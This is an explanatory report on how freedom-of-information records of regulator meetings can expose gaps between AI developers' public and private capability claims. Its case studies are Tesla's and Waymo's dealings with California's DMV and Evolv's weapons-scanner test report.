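# Public records of regulator meetings as evidence about AI developers' capabilities

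## What the records are and how the public can obtain them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) describe their systems to the public in advertisements, research papers and calls with investors, and to governments in meetings, letters and permit applications. Freedom-of-information (FOI) laws sometimes let outsiders see what companies tell governments. These laws give people a right to obtain records that a public body holds, unless a listed ground for secrecy applies. The records matter to people studying AI because they might show that developers' public claims are wrong.

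The public can sometimes obtain a regulator's record of a meeting with a developer. In January 2021 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said he was "highly confident" that the company's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a human that year (Claims Journal, 2021). In March, after a call with a Tesla engineer, an official at California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote in a memo that a tweet by Musk "does not match engineering reality". The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) describes the memo, which the department later released.

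### Capability gaps

A capability gap is a difference between what a developer privately tells or shows officials about a system and what it says about that system in public. The gap is an overstatement if the developer claims more in public than in private, usually because it has a product to sell or money to raise. For example, a company might advertise a machine that works alone while its engineers tell the regulator that a person has to watch it. The gap is an understatement if the developer claims less in public. A developer might tell a security agency that its new model can break into computer networks, but describe it to everyone else as a coding assistant for fear of alarming customers or inviting regulation.

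A gap between a developer's public and private accounts shows that it gave two different descriptions of its system, but the private one is not necessarily accurate. A company whose product would need a permit above a certain level of capability has a reason to understate that capability to the permit office, and a company that wants a government contract has a reason to exaggerate. Determining which description is accurate takes further evidence, ideally a test.

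Still, there are reasons to give the private account some weight. The people in the room are often engineers or lawyers, and officials can ask follow-up questions, unlike readers of an advertisement. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency on a material point is also a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1001.

### The kinds of record

A single meeting can produce half a dozen different documents, and an outsider can learn much more about a system from some than from others.

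The meeting diary is the least detailed of these records. It gives names, a date and perhaps a line on the subject, and a minister's or regulator's office compiles it without technology in mind. Requesters can use it to work out what else to ask for. In April 2025, someone requested the papers behind five entries in the British government's published list of meetings held by Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, including meetings with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025) lists five briefings and three readouts, plus a readout of the Amazon meeting that the department had already published. It lists a briefing but no readout for a roundtable on AI regulation.

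A briefing note is a poor substitute for a readout because officials write it before the meeting, to tell the minister who the visitors are and what they probably want. They often draw on press coverage and the company's own website, so a sentence in a briefing about what a model can do may simply repeat the company's press release. A reader could mistake it for something the company told the government in confidence. A briefing does show what officials believed, or at least what they thought the minister should know.

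A readout, such as the Tesla memo, is an official's summary of what people said, written afterwards. It can differ considerably from the developer's own words, because the note-taker may not be a technical specialist, compresses an hour into a page, and seldom sends the result to the company for correction. A readout that names the speaker and gives the question as well as the answer is much stronger evidence than one that reports what "the company" thinks.

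Emails and slide decks contain the developer's own words. Emails carry dates and senders, which helps when comparing public and private claims made weeks apart, but policy and legal staff write most of them, and many only deal with meeting arrangements. The attachments are often more useful than the emails themselves. A slide deck may hold test results or a product plan that the company has not published, but it is also designed to persuade, and it leaves out whatever the presenter added aloud or conceded under questioning.

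Company filings include permit applications, incident reports and the statements that some firms are legally required to make to investors. Filings probably come closest to a developer's considered knowledge, because the company is accountable for them and its lawyers have usually reviewed them. But the lawyers will also have worded them narrowly, and companies answer only the questions on the form.

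Unlike all of these, the regulator's own test or inspection report is based on officials' examination of the system, or of the factory or laboratory behind it. It need not depend on the developer's word, and it can contradict both the developer's public and private claims. Like any test, it covers only one version under conditions the inspectors chose, sometimes with data or equipment that the company supplied.

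The records that are easiest to get tend to be the least informative. Releasing a diary raises few objections, but a company will call a slide deck of unpublished results a commercial secret, and officials can often withhold a frank readout as part of their own deliberations.

### From request to release

A freedom of information request begins with a letter or a web form. Under the US federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), whose text is in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, any person may request records. The request need only describe them reasonably and follow the agency's published rules. State bodies fall under state laws instead. For example, in *California DMV + Tesla Full Self-Driving*, Marshall (2020) used the public-records site MuckRock to ask California's DMV for all documents on two of Tesla's driving features from 1 January to 22 October 2020, including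 correspondence, safety reports, presentations and permits.

The body then searches for recorded information, the only kind that counts, so a meeting at which nobody took notes may leave nothing to find. In Marshall's case, the DMV replied after eight days that it needed a 14-day extension to collect records from other offices. It sent a first batch on 13 November and the rest of what it was willing to release on 20 November, 29 days after the request.

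Deadlines for answering requests vary by jurisdiction. A US agency has 20 working days to decide, and can usually add no more than ten in "unusual circumstances". If it misses the deadline, the requester may go straight to court. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001), which governs access to EU institutions' documents, allows 15 working days and, in exceptional cases, 15 more. Australia's Freedom of Information Act 1982 sets an initial limit of 30 calendar days. Britain's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2000) sets 20 working days but lets a body take whatever further time is "reasonable" to weigh the public interest. The answer to the request about Peter Kyle's meetings took 38 working days.

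If the records contain a company's information, the body will normally consult the company, known in FOI law as the submitter, before release. In the United States, Executive Order 12600 of 1987 tells federal agencies to notify submitters of confidential commercial information, give them time to object, and explain in writing any decision to overrule them. The EU Regulation requires consultation on third-party documents unless it is already clear whether they should be released (Article 4(4)), and section 27 of the Australian Act requires it where a business might reasonably want to argue against release. The duty is weaker in Britain, where the Act leaves consultation to a code of practice under section 45. *The Freedom of Information (FOI) Act*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, tells them that a public body will "normally" take reasonable steps to contact them.

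Officials then redact the passages that an exemption covers and release the rest. US law requires them to release any part they can reasonably separate, and to mark on the page how much they deleted and under which exemption, unless the mark itself would do harm. The label (b)(4) means that the agency regards the passage as a company's commercial information, and (b)(5) means that it regards the passage as the government's own internal discussion or legal advice. A researcher looking for a developer's private claims should generally challenge (b)(4) redactions before (b)(5) ones.

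In its letter of 20 November, the DMV said it had withheld some documents under attorney-client privilege and the deliberative process privilege, which protects officials' internal advice, because disclosure would damage candour between its staff and senior policymakers. It named Miguel Acosta, chief of the Autonomous Vehicles Branch, as the person responsible for the decision. Acosta wrote the Tesla memo the following March. An official who deals with the companies may therefore also decide which records of those dealings the public sees.

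Requesters can publish the records they receive. US agencies must post online any released record that people have requested three or more times, and many public bodies elsewhere keep a list, called a disclosure log, of what they have released.

A requester who gets a refusal can appeal:

- In the United States the appeal goes to the head of the agency. The requester has at least 90 days to file it, and the agency has 20 working days to answer.
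- In Britain the requester normally asks the body for an internal review, then complains to the Information Commissioner under section 50, and can take the Commissioner's decision to a tribunal.
- In the EU a second, "confirmatory" application to the same institution comes first, within 15 working days of the refusal. After that the requester can sue or complain to the European Ombudsman.
- Australia offers internal review, review by its own Information Commissioner and then a tribunal.
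- California has no administrative appeal at all, so the next step there is a court.

US courts give the requester a fairly strong position. The judge decides the case afresh and may read the disputed records in private, and the agency must justify withholding them. The agency usually has to file a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. Even when the government wins, this list can reveal that a particular slide deck or test report exists. A requester who substantially prevails may recover legal fees.

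### How a company can sue to stop a release

The submitter can also go to court, in what is known in the United States as a reverse-FOIA suit. The Supreme Court set the rules for these suits in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), in which Chrysler tried to stop the government from releasing reports about the company's workforce. The Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to, so FOIA itself gave Chrysler no right to secrecy. But the company could ask a court to review the decision to release under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenges to federal agencies.

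In practice, the submitter then relies on a third statute, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The submitter argues that its information falls within FOIA's commercial exemption, so FOIA does not authorize its release and releasing it would violate the Trade Secrets Act. If the judge agrees, the agency's decision is unlawful and the records are not released.

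In principle, the rules for the two kinds of suit favour openness. When a requester sues, the judge gives no special deference to the agency's view of what is commercially secret. When a submitter sues, the judge normally asks only whether the agency acted lawfully and reasonably given the material it had. But a temporary order can still help the company by holding the records back for months, and the model or product they describe may be obsolete by then.

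The ways a company can challenge the release of its records vary by jurisdiction. In *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012), a California appeal court recognised reverse suits, which seek to stop an agency from releasing records, under the state's public records law. In the EU, a company can ask the General Court to annul a decision to release its documents and to suspend the release until the court rules. Australia's Freedom of Information Act lets a business that objected to a release seek review, and the agency must withhold the document until the review is over. Britain's Freedom of Information Act gives a company that submitted a document no appeal of its own, so the company must seek judicial review or an injunction for breach of confidence.

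### What the laws keep closed

Four grounds for secrecy matter most for records about AI systems: commercial secrets, information given in confidence, officials' internal deliberation, and national security. All five laws protect these interests in some form. They differ in which grounds are subject to a public-interest test, a comparison of the public benefit of release with the harm to the protected interest. The table marks those grounds "weighed".

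| Law | Commercial secrets | Given in confidence | Internal deliberation | National security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US FOIA, 5 U.S.C. § 552 | (b)(4): not weighed | (b)(4) again: not weighed | (b)(5): not weighed | (b)(1), classified records: not weighed |
| California Public Records Act, Government Code § 7920.000 onward | § 7927.705 with Evidence Code § 1060: not weighed, but fails if secrecy would conceal fraud or work injustice | § 7927.705 with Evidence Code § 1040: weighed, unless a statute forbids release | § 7922.000: weighed | No general ground; § 7922.000: weighed |
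| UK Freedom of Information Act 2000 | s. 43: weighed | s. 41: not weighed | ss. 35 and 36: weighed | s. 23 (security bodies): not weighed; s. 24: weighed |
| EU Regulation 1049/2001 | Art. 4(2): weighed | No separate ground; Art. 4(2) if commercial: weighed | Art. 4(3): weighed | Art. 4(1)(a): not weighed |
| Australia's FOI Act 1982 | s 47: not weighed; s 47G (other business information): weighed | s 45: not weighed | s 47C: weighed | s 33: not weighed |

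California renumbered its Public Records Act from the start of 2023, so older letters cite the old section numbers. The DMV's 2020 refusal relied on §§ 6254(k) and 6255, which are now §§ 7927.705 and 7922.000. The Australian entries might also have needed revising, but the government's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (Parliament of Australia, 2025) left the Senate's agenda in March 2026 without becoming law.

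The American rules are less harsh than the "not weighed" entries in their column suggest. Since 2016 an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. An agency therefore cannot withhold harmless records merely because they fit a category, though this condition does not let a requester argue that the public needs to know whether a product works. Much depends on the word "confidential" in (b)(4). The statute does not define it, so courts have had to interpret it, including in a dispute over Boeing's records.

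Where a law does call for weighing, the default may be release or refusal. British bodies must release a record unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and California's § 7922.000 requires that it "clearly" outweigh it. In Australia, according to the Information Commissioner's guidance, *Part 6 conditional exemptions*, a conditionally exempt document can be withheld only if the factors against disclosure are heavier. Under the EU Regulation, the default is refusal once release would undermine a commercial interest, and only an "overriding" public interest in disclosure can change that. Wyatt's *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure*, a critical study of how the EU's courts have read that phrase, finds that it has little force.

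Two provisions of British law affect the release of capability claims. *Freedom of Information Act 2000, Section 41* (2000) exempts information provided in confidence and has no public-interest test of its own. But it applies only where release would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over, and judges accept public interest as a defence to such a suit. The public interest is therefore still weighed, though the balance favours secrecy. Section 35 of the same Act, on the making of government policy, requires officials to have regard to the particular public interest in factual information that serves as background to a decision. A developer's statement of what its system can do, recorded in a policy paper, arguably qualifies.

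Refusals on security grounds are the hardest to overturn, so FOI is probably better at exposing overstated capabilities than understated ones. A record that exposes an overstatement shows a product doing less than advertised, which embarrasses the company but rarely concerns the intelligence services. The security exemptions closely fit the kind of record that would expose an understatement, because it would describe a dangerous ability that the public has not heard about. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cited both section 23 and section 24 when it answered the request about Kyle's meetings. One of its reasons was that hostile readers could combine the papers with public information into "a detailed image of the capabilities and vulnerabilities of the firms".

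## Tesla and Waymo at the California Department of Motor Vehicles

California's DMV licenses car makers and dealers, issues the permits companies need to run autonomous vehicles on the state's roads, and can punish misleading advertisements for such vehicles. Tesla and Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, have therefore both had to explain their technology to its officials. In 2021 the department released much of what Tesla had told it, but in 2022 Waymo persuaded a judge to block the release of its own answers.

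### The levels of driving automation

The department and both companies describe cars using SAE International's scale of driving automation. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when it signals. A Level 4 car can drive with nobody in the driver's seat, but only within limits such as a mapped part of a city. Electrek (2025) puts Waymo's taxis at this level. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could. California's permit rules start at Level 3.

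The scale classifies cars by how the manufacturer intends to divide the work between car and driver, not by how well the car drives. A car that covers a thousand miles without a mistake is still at Level 2 if its maker requires the driver to supervise, so a company has some freedom to choose its own level.

### Tesla's letters and Musk's forecasts

In October 2020 Tesla gave a few dozen customers a test version of the software it sells as "Full Self-Driving" (FSD). The department wanted to know whether Tesla would require less supervision from drivers once every customer had the software, particularly City Streets, the feature for driving in towns.

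Tesla first replied on 20 November. Ars Technica quotes its statement that the beta was "not capable of recognizing or responding" to many things, including static objects, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads. Acosta, the Autonomous Vehicles Branch chief, then asked which of these limitations would remain in the final release, according to EV Pulse. In December Eric Williams, an associate general counsel at Tesla, answered that the beta's functionality would "remain largely unchanged" in the version for all customers. In an extract published by The Deep Dive, Williams ruled out any change that would make the system responsible for the whole task of driving, so City Streets would stay at Level 2. On 28 December Williams told the department by email that the wider FSD package was also "representative of SAE Level 2", according to Autoblog (2021).

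That month Musk said in an interview that he was "extremely confident" Tesla's cars would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021, and the following January he made his "highly confident" remark to investors. In April 2019 he had predicted Level 5 by the end of 2020.

The letters do not flatly contradict Musk, because Williams was mostly describing one feature and added that "true autonomous features" would come later, after their own rounds of development and testing. Tesla could in principle have been working on a separate Level 5 system. But Musk had told investors in 2019 that the existing software would reach that level in steps, first by gaining all the necessary features and then by becoming reliable enough for the driver to stop paying attention. Customers who paid $10,000 for FSD had good reason to think the beta was an early version of the finished product. It is also hard to see how Tesla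 could have fitted a new cycle of development, validation and early release into the twelve months Musk had allowed.

### The call of 9 March 2021

The department eventually asked Tesla about the discrepancy. On 9 March 2021, four officials held a half-hour video call with four Tesla employees, including Williams and CJ Moore, the director of Autopilot software. Acosta wrote a memo the same day, which the California DMV (2021) later released.

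The officials asked Moore to address Musk's messaging about Level 5 "from an engineering perspective". Acosta summarised the answer as "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ." Tesla was at Level 2, and to reach higher levels it would need to get to "1 or 2 million miles per driver interaction", which presumably means one human intervention in that distance. Tesla's staff said Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", and they could not say whether those rates would bring the cars to Level 5 by the end of the year.

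Tesla's target of at most one intervention per million miles is the most useful technical detail in the memo. The pilot then had 824 cars, all but 71 of them with Tesla employees, and participants had driven just over 153,000 miles with City Streets. Even if no driver had intervened, that would have been too few miles to show that Tesla had met its target. By a standard statistical rule, it takes about three million miles without an intervention, roughly twenty times what the pilot had covered, to establish with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one per million miles. Acosta did not record how often drivers had intervened, so the memo does not show how far Tesla was from its target.

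It is also slightly unclear which tweet Moore was rejecting. The tweets Acosta cites in the memo are about the size of the pilot and a button for downloading the beta. Jalopnik's *'Elon's Tweet Does Not Match Engineering Reality'* suggested that Moore meant one of the tweets about the button. That seems unlikely, since the question and the rest of Moore's answer were about Level 5. Acosta was also paraphrasing Moore, who may have put the point more gently.

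### How PlainSite obtained the memo

PlainSite, a website that publishes legal documents, had already obtained Tesla's letters through a records request. Autoblog published an article about them on the day of the call. On 12 April PlainSite's founder, Aaron Greenspan, asked the department for "all notes, memoranda and e-mails" about any telephone call between Williams and Acosta in March. Because the request was limited to two people and one month, officials had little to search. They replied on 6 May, 24 days later, and PlainSite published the file that day.

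The department withheld some emails and drafts and redacted part of the memo, citing the same deliberative process privilege as in 2020. Acosta was again the official responsible for the decision, which this time concerned his own notes. According to Jalopnik, the redaction covered the sentence about engineering reality. But the file that circulated online still contains that sentence as text, so someone may have covered the words without deleting them.

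If so, the memo's most famous line reached the public by mistake. The redaction was arguably wrong in any case, because the line reports what a company told officials, whereas the privilege protects what officials discuss among themselves. Even without that line, readers would have learned that Tesla was at Level 2 and could not confirm Musk's date.

### Tesla's reason to say "Level 2"

Tesla had good reason to make modest claims to the California DMV. A company that tests cars at Level 3 or above in California needs a permit, and must then report its collisions, test mileage and disengagements (when the automation gives way to the driver). By repeatedly describing their client's technology as "Level 2", Tesla's lawyers also kept hundreds of cars outside the permit system. The penalty for going without a required permit can affect customers too. Police can remove such cars from the road,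 a department spokesperson said in InsideEVs' *Tesla Is Under Review By California's DMV For Claims About FSD*. On 21 April 2021, Acosta wrote to remind Williams that Tesla had committed to seek permits if it developed anything at Level 3 or higher.

Robohub's *California's AV testing rules apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2022) argues that the state's rules cover automated driving systems that are still in development, even while a human supervises the tests. On that reading, the rules applied to Tesla's system because the company was trying to build a driverless car, and the system's current level of automation did not exempt it.

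The "Level 2" label is therefore weak evidence of what the software could do. The department had better evidence from several demonstrations of the beta, which its director, Steve Gordon, described in a letter to a California state senator that the press reported in January 2022. Gordon wrote that at a demonstration in November 2020 the vehicle "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own" (quoted by TechYes). Officials had consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, before concluding that the beta was a Level 2 system.

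A company can still try to influence a regulator's examination. Tesla later pressed the Dutch vehicle authority to scale back its review of FSD and objected to a bill of €365,000, according to emails obtained by Reuters and described in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). But nothing suggests that Tesla made its software drive badly for the California regulators, and the absence of a Level 5 Tesla by the end of 2021 supports their assessment.

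The permit rules also explain the lawyers' letters better than they explain Moore's answer. To avoid needing a permit, Tesla only had to say that its cars were currently Level 2. It gained much less by disowning the chief executive's forecast in front of four officials, one of whom was taking notes. Disowning the forecast did help somewhat, because a company that expected Level 5 within months would have faced questions about why it had not applied for a permit.

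Whatever Moore's motives were, the memo is strong evidence that the people in charge of Tesla's software, meeting with a regulator in March 2021, would not support a date Musk had given investors six weeks earlier. Investors needed to know this even if Musk later turned out to be right.

This does not mean Musk was lying. Electrek's *Tesla is more cautious about Full Self-Driving timeline with regulators* called the affair overblown. Its writer, Fred Lambert, thought it obvious that engineers would be more careful with a regulator than Musk was on Twitter, and that Musk probably believed his own timelines. Lambert also pointed out that Greenspan was suing Musk, which is a reason to be careful with Greenspan's commentary, but the file came from the department. Lambert's point about belief is stronger, because "extrapolating" is a fair description of an honest but over-optimistic forecast.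 Acosta recorded nothing about what Musk had heard from the engineers, so anyone alleging fraud would need evidence of that from elsewhere.

### The false-advertising case

On 17 May 2021, 11 days after the memo's release, the Los Angeles Times (2021) reported that the department was reviewing Tesla's marketing. State rules allow the department to penalise a manufacturer for advertising a vehicle as autonomous when it is not.

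The memo's publication may have led the department to act sooner, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The department had known the memo's contents since March, and Acosta's letter of 21 April had already warned Tesla that public misunderstanding of the technology "can have tragic consequences". Two fatal Tesla crashes had also been in the news, one in Texas four days before that letter and one near Fontana, California, the day before PlainSite published the memo.

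The department filed formal charges in July 2022. The accusation against Tesla's dealer licence, California DMV's *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* (2022), relies on text that Tesla's website displayed on five dates from 28 May 2021 onward, and does not mention the memo. The cited text included the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a statement that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Another passage said the car would check its owner's calendar, drive to the next appointment and park itself.

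Tesla's website also carried a disclaimer that the current features required supervision and "do not make the vehicle autonomous". The department argued that the disclaimer contradicted the advertising and did not remedy it. Since Tesla said publicly that the cars needed supervision, the department did not need a private admission of this. The new information in the memo was about Musk's forecast, whereas the charges were about the website.

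The call may still have helped the department's lawyers. Jennifer Berry, whom the charge lists as assistant chief counsel, was on the call and received Acosta's notes the next morning. According to WardsAuto, the department's evidence at the July 2025 hearing included emails, website text, social media posts and customer complaints. Some of those emails could have been Tesla's messages to the department, but that is a guess.

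Tesla's defence relied partly on its past dealings with the department. In the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, the company argued that officials had known about the two product names since 2014 and 2016, had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, and had never indicated a possible problem. It also claimed a constitutional right to free speech. On the question of approval, both sides could have quoted Acosta's April letter. Acosta warned about misunderstanding and asked for clear communication with customers, but asked Tesla to "continue" that communication and objected to neither name.

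The administrative law judge found against Tesla in November 2025, writing that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025) reports that the department adopted the findings on 16 December but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturer licence's suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer licence's suspension took effect. Four years after Musk's deadline, the department also stated that cars with these features still could not operate as autonomous vehicles.

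Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing, having already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that there would be no suspension. By then, Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling. In its complaint, dated 13 February 2026, Tesla said the department had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

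### Tesla's robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area

Later records show a similar gap for Tesla's taxi service. In July 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla was "getting the regulatory permission to launch" driverless cabs in the Bay Area, and posted that they would arrive "probably in a month or two". Reuters' *Musk's robotaxi plans for San Francisco alarmed, confused regulators, emails show* (2025) opens with these statements. Its reporters obtained emails between California officials, federal officials and a Tesla policy employee.

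Tesla had not applied for the permits it needed. State officials told Reuters that Tesla planned to offer pre-arranged, invitation-only rides in cars with human drivers, under a type of permit that limousine companies normally use. A senior transport official asked whether Tesla would correct the "public confusion", but the policy employee did not answer directly.

Politico obtained further records. Futurism's *On Its Knees* quotes an email to Acosta in which Casey Blaine, a senior regulatory lawyer at Tesla, wrote that the company was "aware of the various permitting requirements". Blaine acknowledged that autonomous rides, with or without a driver in the car, would need more permits from both the department and the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services. *Tesla is unable to move forward with its autonomous taxi service* (2025) reports that Tesla and the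 department had met at least five times since the start of 2024, but that Politico found no correspondence between Tesla and Acosta's branch from January 2025 until the spring.

Reporters could have learned much of this without a records request. San Jose Inside's *Tesla's Bay Area Employees-only 'Robotaxi' Rollout in Bay Area Has Human Driver* quoted the utilities commission's public statement that Tesla had no approval for autonomous passenger service "nor has the company applied". The emails also showed that Tesla's own staff understood this while Musk was telling investors that permission was on its way.

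These records are mainly about permission, which is only indirect evidence of capability, since a company could have excellent software and no permit. Tesla's test mileage is more informative. Tesla has long held the department's basic permit, which allows testing with a safety driver, but Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* reports that the company logged no autonomous miles in the state for six straight years. According to CBT News, the department's proposed rules would require 50,000 such miles before a company could apply to test without a driver.

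A company that believed its software was nearly ready for California would probably have started accumulating those miles. But Tesla may have preferred to avoid the reporting that comes with them, and it launched its robotaxis first in Austin, Texas, where the rules were looser. The Californian records are not enough to determine how well the software drove there.

### Waymo's lawsuit

In early 2021, Waymo applied for a permit to deploy autonomous vehicles on California's public streets. The department sent follow-up questions about how the cars worked, and Waymo marked both its application and its answers as confidential.

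That October the department told Waymo that someone had requested the records. Waymo supplied a redacted version, the requester objected to some of the redactions, and Waymo withdrew a few of them in January 2022. The department then said it would release everything unless a court ordered otherwise. Waymo sued, and on 31 January it won a temporary order blocking the release of the passages still redacted.

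According to CleanTechnica (2022), the disputed material covered how Waymo's emergency backup system worked, how the cars handled certain conditions, and how the company investigated and corrected the causes of collisions. These are the details a safety researcher would most want to read. Waymo argued that the information had taken years of expensive work to produce and that competitors would exploit it. It also warned of "a chilling effect across the industry" (quoted in Techwire), saying other companies would hesitate to develop the technology in California if the state gave away their trade secrets.

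In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), a Sacramento County Superior Court judge granted Waymo a preliminary injunction, which blocks release of the disputed records while the case continues. The ruling, dated 22 February, was tentative and would become final unless a party asked for a hearing. The judge rated Waymo's chance of winning the full case as "very high" because Waymo had filed detailed declarations about its secrets and she had no evidence of the fraud or injustice that would defeat California's trade-secret exemption. She also found that release would do Waymo great harm, while nobody had shown that delay would harm anyone else.

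Nobody had argued for release. The department told the court that it did not oppose the injunction, and the requester, whose name never became public according to Kennedy, did not appear. This helps explain why the judge saw no evidence of injustice. A requester might have argued, for example, that people who share the road with driverless cars have a strong interest in how those cars respond to danger. The law firm O'Hagan Meyer (2022) presented the decision to businesses as a roadmap for protecting what they submit to state agencies. That is reasonable practical advice, but an unopposed preliminary order from a trial court does not bind other judges.

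### Why Tesla's records came out and Waymo's did not

The main difference was what the companies had told the department. Tesla listed things its software could not do, and a competitor gains little from knowing that a rival's beta struggles with construction zones. Waymo explained how its cars worked, and a competitor could copy that.

Who wrote the documents also mattered. A company can mark its own answers confidential, but it has less control over the notes an official makes after a call. When the department replied to Greenspan, it cited only protections for its own deliberations and drafts. It did not claim that the file contained Tesla's trade secrets or mention consulting Tesla. Waymo, by contrast, had three months to propose redactions, negotiate over them and prepare a lawsuit.

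The permit system caused both differences. Waymo had to answer detailed questions because it wanted to run cars with nobody at the wheel. Tesla stayed at Level 2, so it never had to file such an application, and officials learned about its software through letters and calls. Officials therefore had a fuller technical record of the more capable system, but that record also had stronger legal protection. Waymo's redactions prevent outsiders from checking its public claims, but they are not evidence that it was exaggerating.

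Tesla has since become the more secretive of the two. In November 2025 Electrek reported that Tesla was lobbying California to keep robotaxi data confidential while Waymo argued for transparency. A year later the federal road-safety regulator asked Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi. Tesla answered, but the public version of its reply contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

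## Evolv's weapons scanner and Presto's drive-through assistant

Acosta's memo on the Tesla call gave the company's reliability target but not how often drivers had intervened. Records on two less famous AI products include figures on how the products performed. Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, sells a scanner that checks people for weapons as they enter schools and stadiums. Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice assistant that took drive-through orders. The figures contradicted both companies' marketing, and a federal agency later took action against each company.

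### What Evolv claimed

People walk through the scanner, Evolv Express, without stopping or emptying their pockets. According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), it uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of the objects they carry. Software trained on weapons and harmless objects then decides whether to raise an alarm. The venue chooses the sensitivity, and a higher setting catches more weapons but produces more false alarms.

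Ordinary metal detectors involve the same trade-off. Evolv sold its scanner on the claim that AI largely removed it. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* (2022) quotes its chief executive, Peter George, as saying in 2021 that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives". Evolv's homepage promised "Weapons-Free Zones". The company said it could screen people ten times faster than metal detectors, and it charged roughly ten times as much, according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Evolv Technology* (2023).

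### The test in Columbus

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) is part of the University of Southern Mississippi, a public university. It runs "operational exercises", in which it sets up a security product at a real event and experts score the product from zero to three on a list of criteria. In October 2021, it tested Evolv Express at the entrance to a soccer match in Columbus, Ohio.

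The scanner missed large knives in ten of 24 walk-throughs (42%). It detected some types of knife every time or most of the time and never detected others, and its score for knives was 1.3. NBC 5 Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* gives a matching detection rate of 58%, but the trade publication IPVM puts it at 53%. Conor Healy, who leads IPVM's government research, recalled that the scanner was on its second-highest sensitivity setting. A venue using a lower setting would probably miss more knives.

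The scanner did much better with guns, and detected many types every time. The exception was the micro-compact pistol, which it detected 92% of the time, missing it twice. One evaluator noted that the rate had been 100% "prior to adding additional rigors", from which IPVM inferred that the rate under the harder conditions was below 92%.

If the 24 walk-throughs were a random sample, the true detection rate for knives could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 76%. The rate also depends heavily on which knives the testers brought. But even a small sample can refute a claim to detect all large knives, because a few clear misses are enough. The best defence of George is probably the word "tactical", and The Capitol Forum quotes Healy as willing to give the company "some leeway" for that reason.

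### The public and private versions

NCS4 published its report in March 2022, with an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. A longer version stayed private. The two differ most on weapons:

| | Public version (25 pages) | Private version (52 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon detection | One average score, 2.7 | Separate results for eight categories |
| Large knives | No separate result | 58% detected, score 1.3 |
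| Micro-compact pistols | No separate result | 92% detected |
| Evaluators' comments on knives | Removed | "Not consistent", "unreliable" |
| Evaluators' advice | Removed | Full transparency with potential customers |

The overall score was high partly because NCS4 gave trivial criteria the same weight as important ones. A working icon for connection problems counted as much as finding knives. Evolv also earned full marks for sending an email after an alert.

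Evolv had chosen many of these criteria itself. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes more than 1,000 pages of documents on how the two organisations worked together. NCS4 sent Evolv a template in July 2021. Evolv returned a draft three weeks later and supplied the final list the day before the test. An NCS4 director called the list "a bit on the short side" and suggested adding whatever Evolv liked to show in its demonstrations. The test covered small everyday objects but not laptops or umbrellas, which were already known to set off the scanner.

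Evolv also paid for the test. A draft agreement names the company as "sponsor", and two people familiar with the costs told IPVM that such a test cost about $20,000. Evolv separately sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, listed at $10,000 each.

After NCS4 circulated its draft in December 2021, an Evolv vice-president, Richard Abraham, wrote that "the results appear lower than expected". At least 14 drafts followed. In the version of 19 January 2022, an Evolv employee used tracked changes to delete the 1.3 score and the finding that knives "were not consistently detected". Evolv also had an evaluator's comment that the scanner could not detect metals without iron removed. A warning that umbrellas and similar objects "will" cause false alerts was changed to say that they "may".

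NCS4 did not accept every request from Evolv. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief, Dana Loof, asked whether NCS4 could delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm, but the score stayed in. When the report came out, Abraham called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party" in *NCS⁴ and Evolv Express®* without mentioning the payment. George told investors that the results were "very positive".

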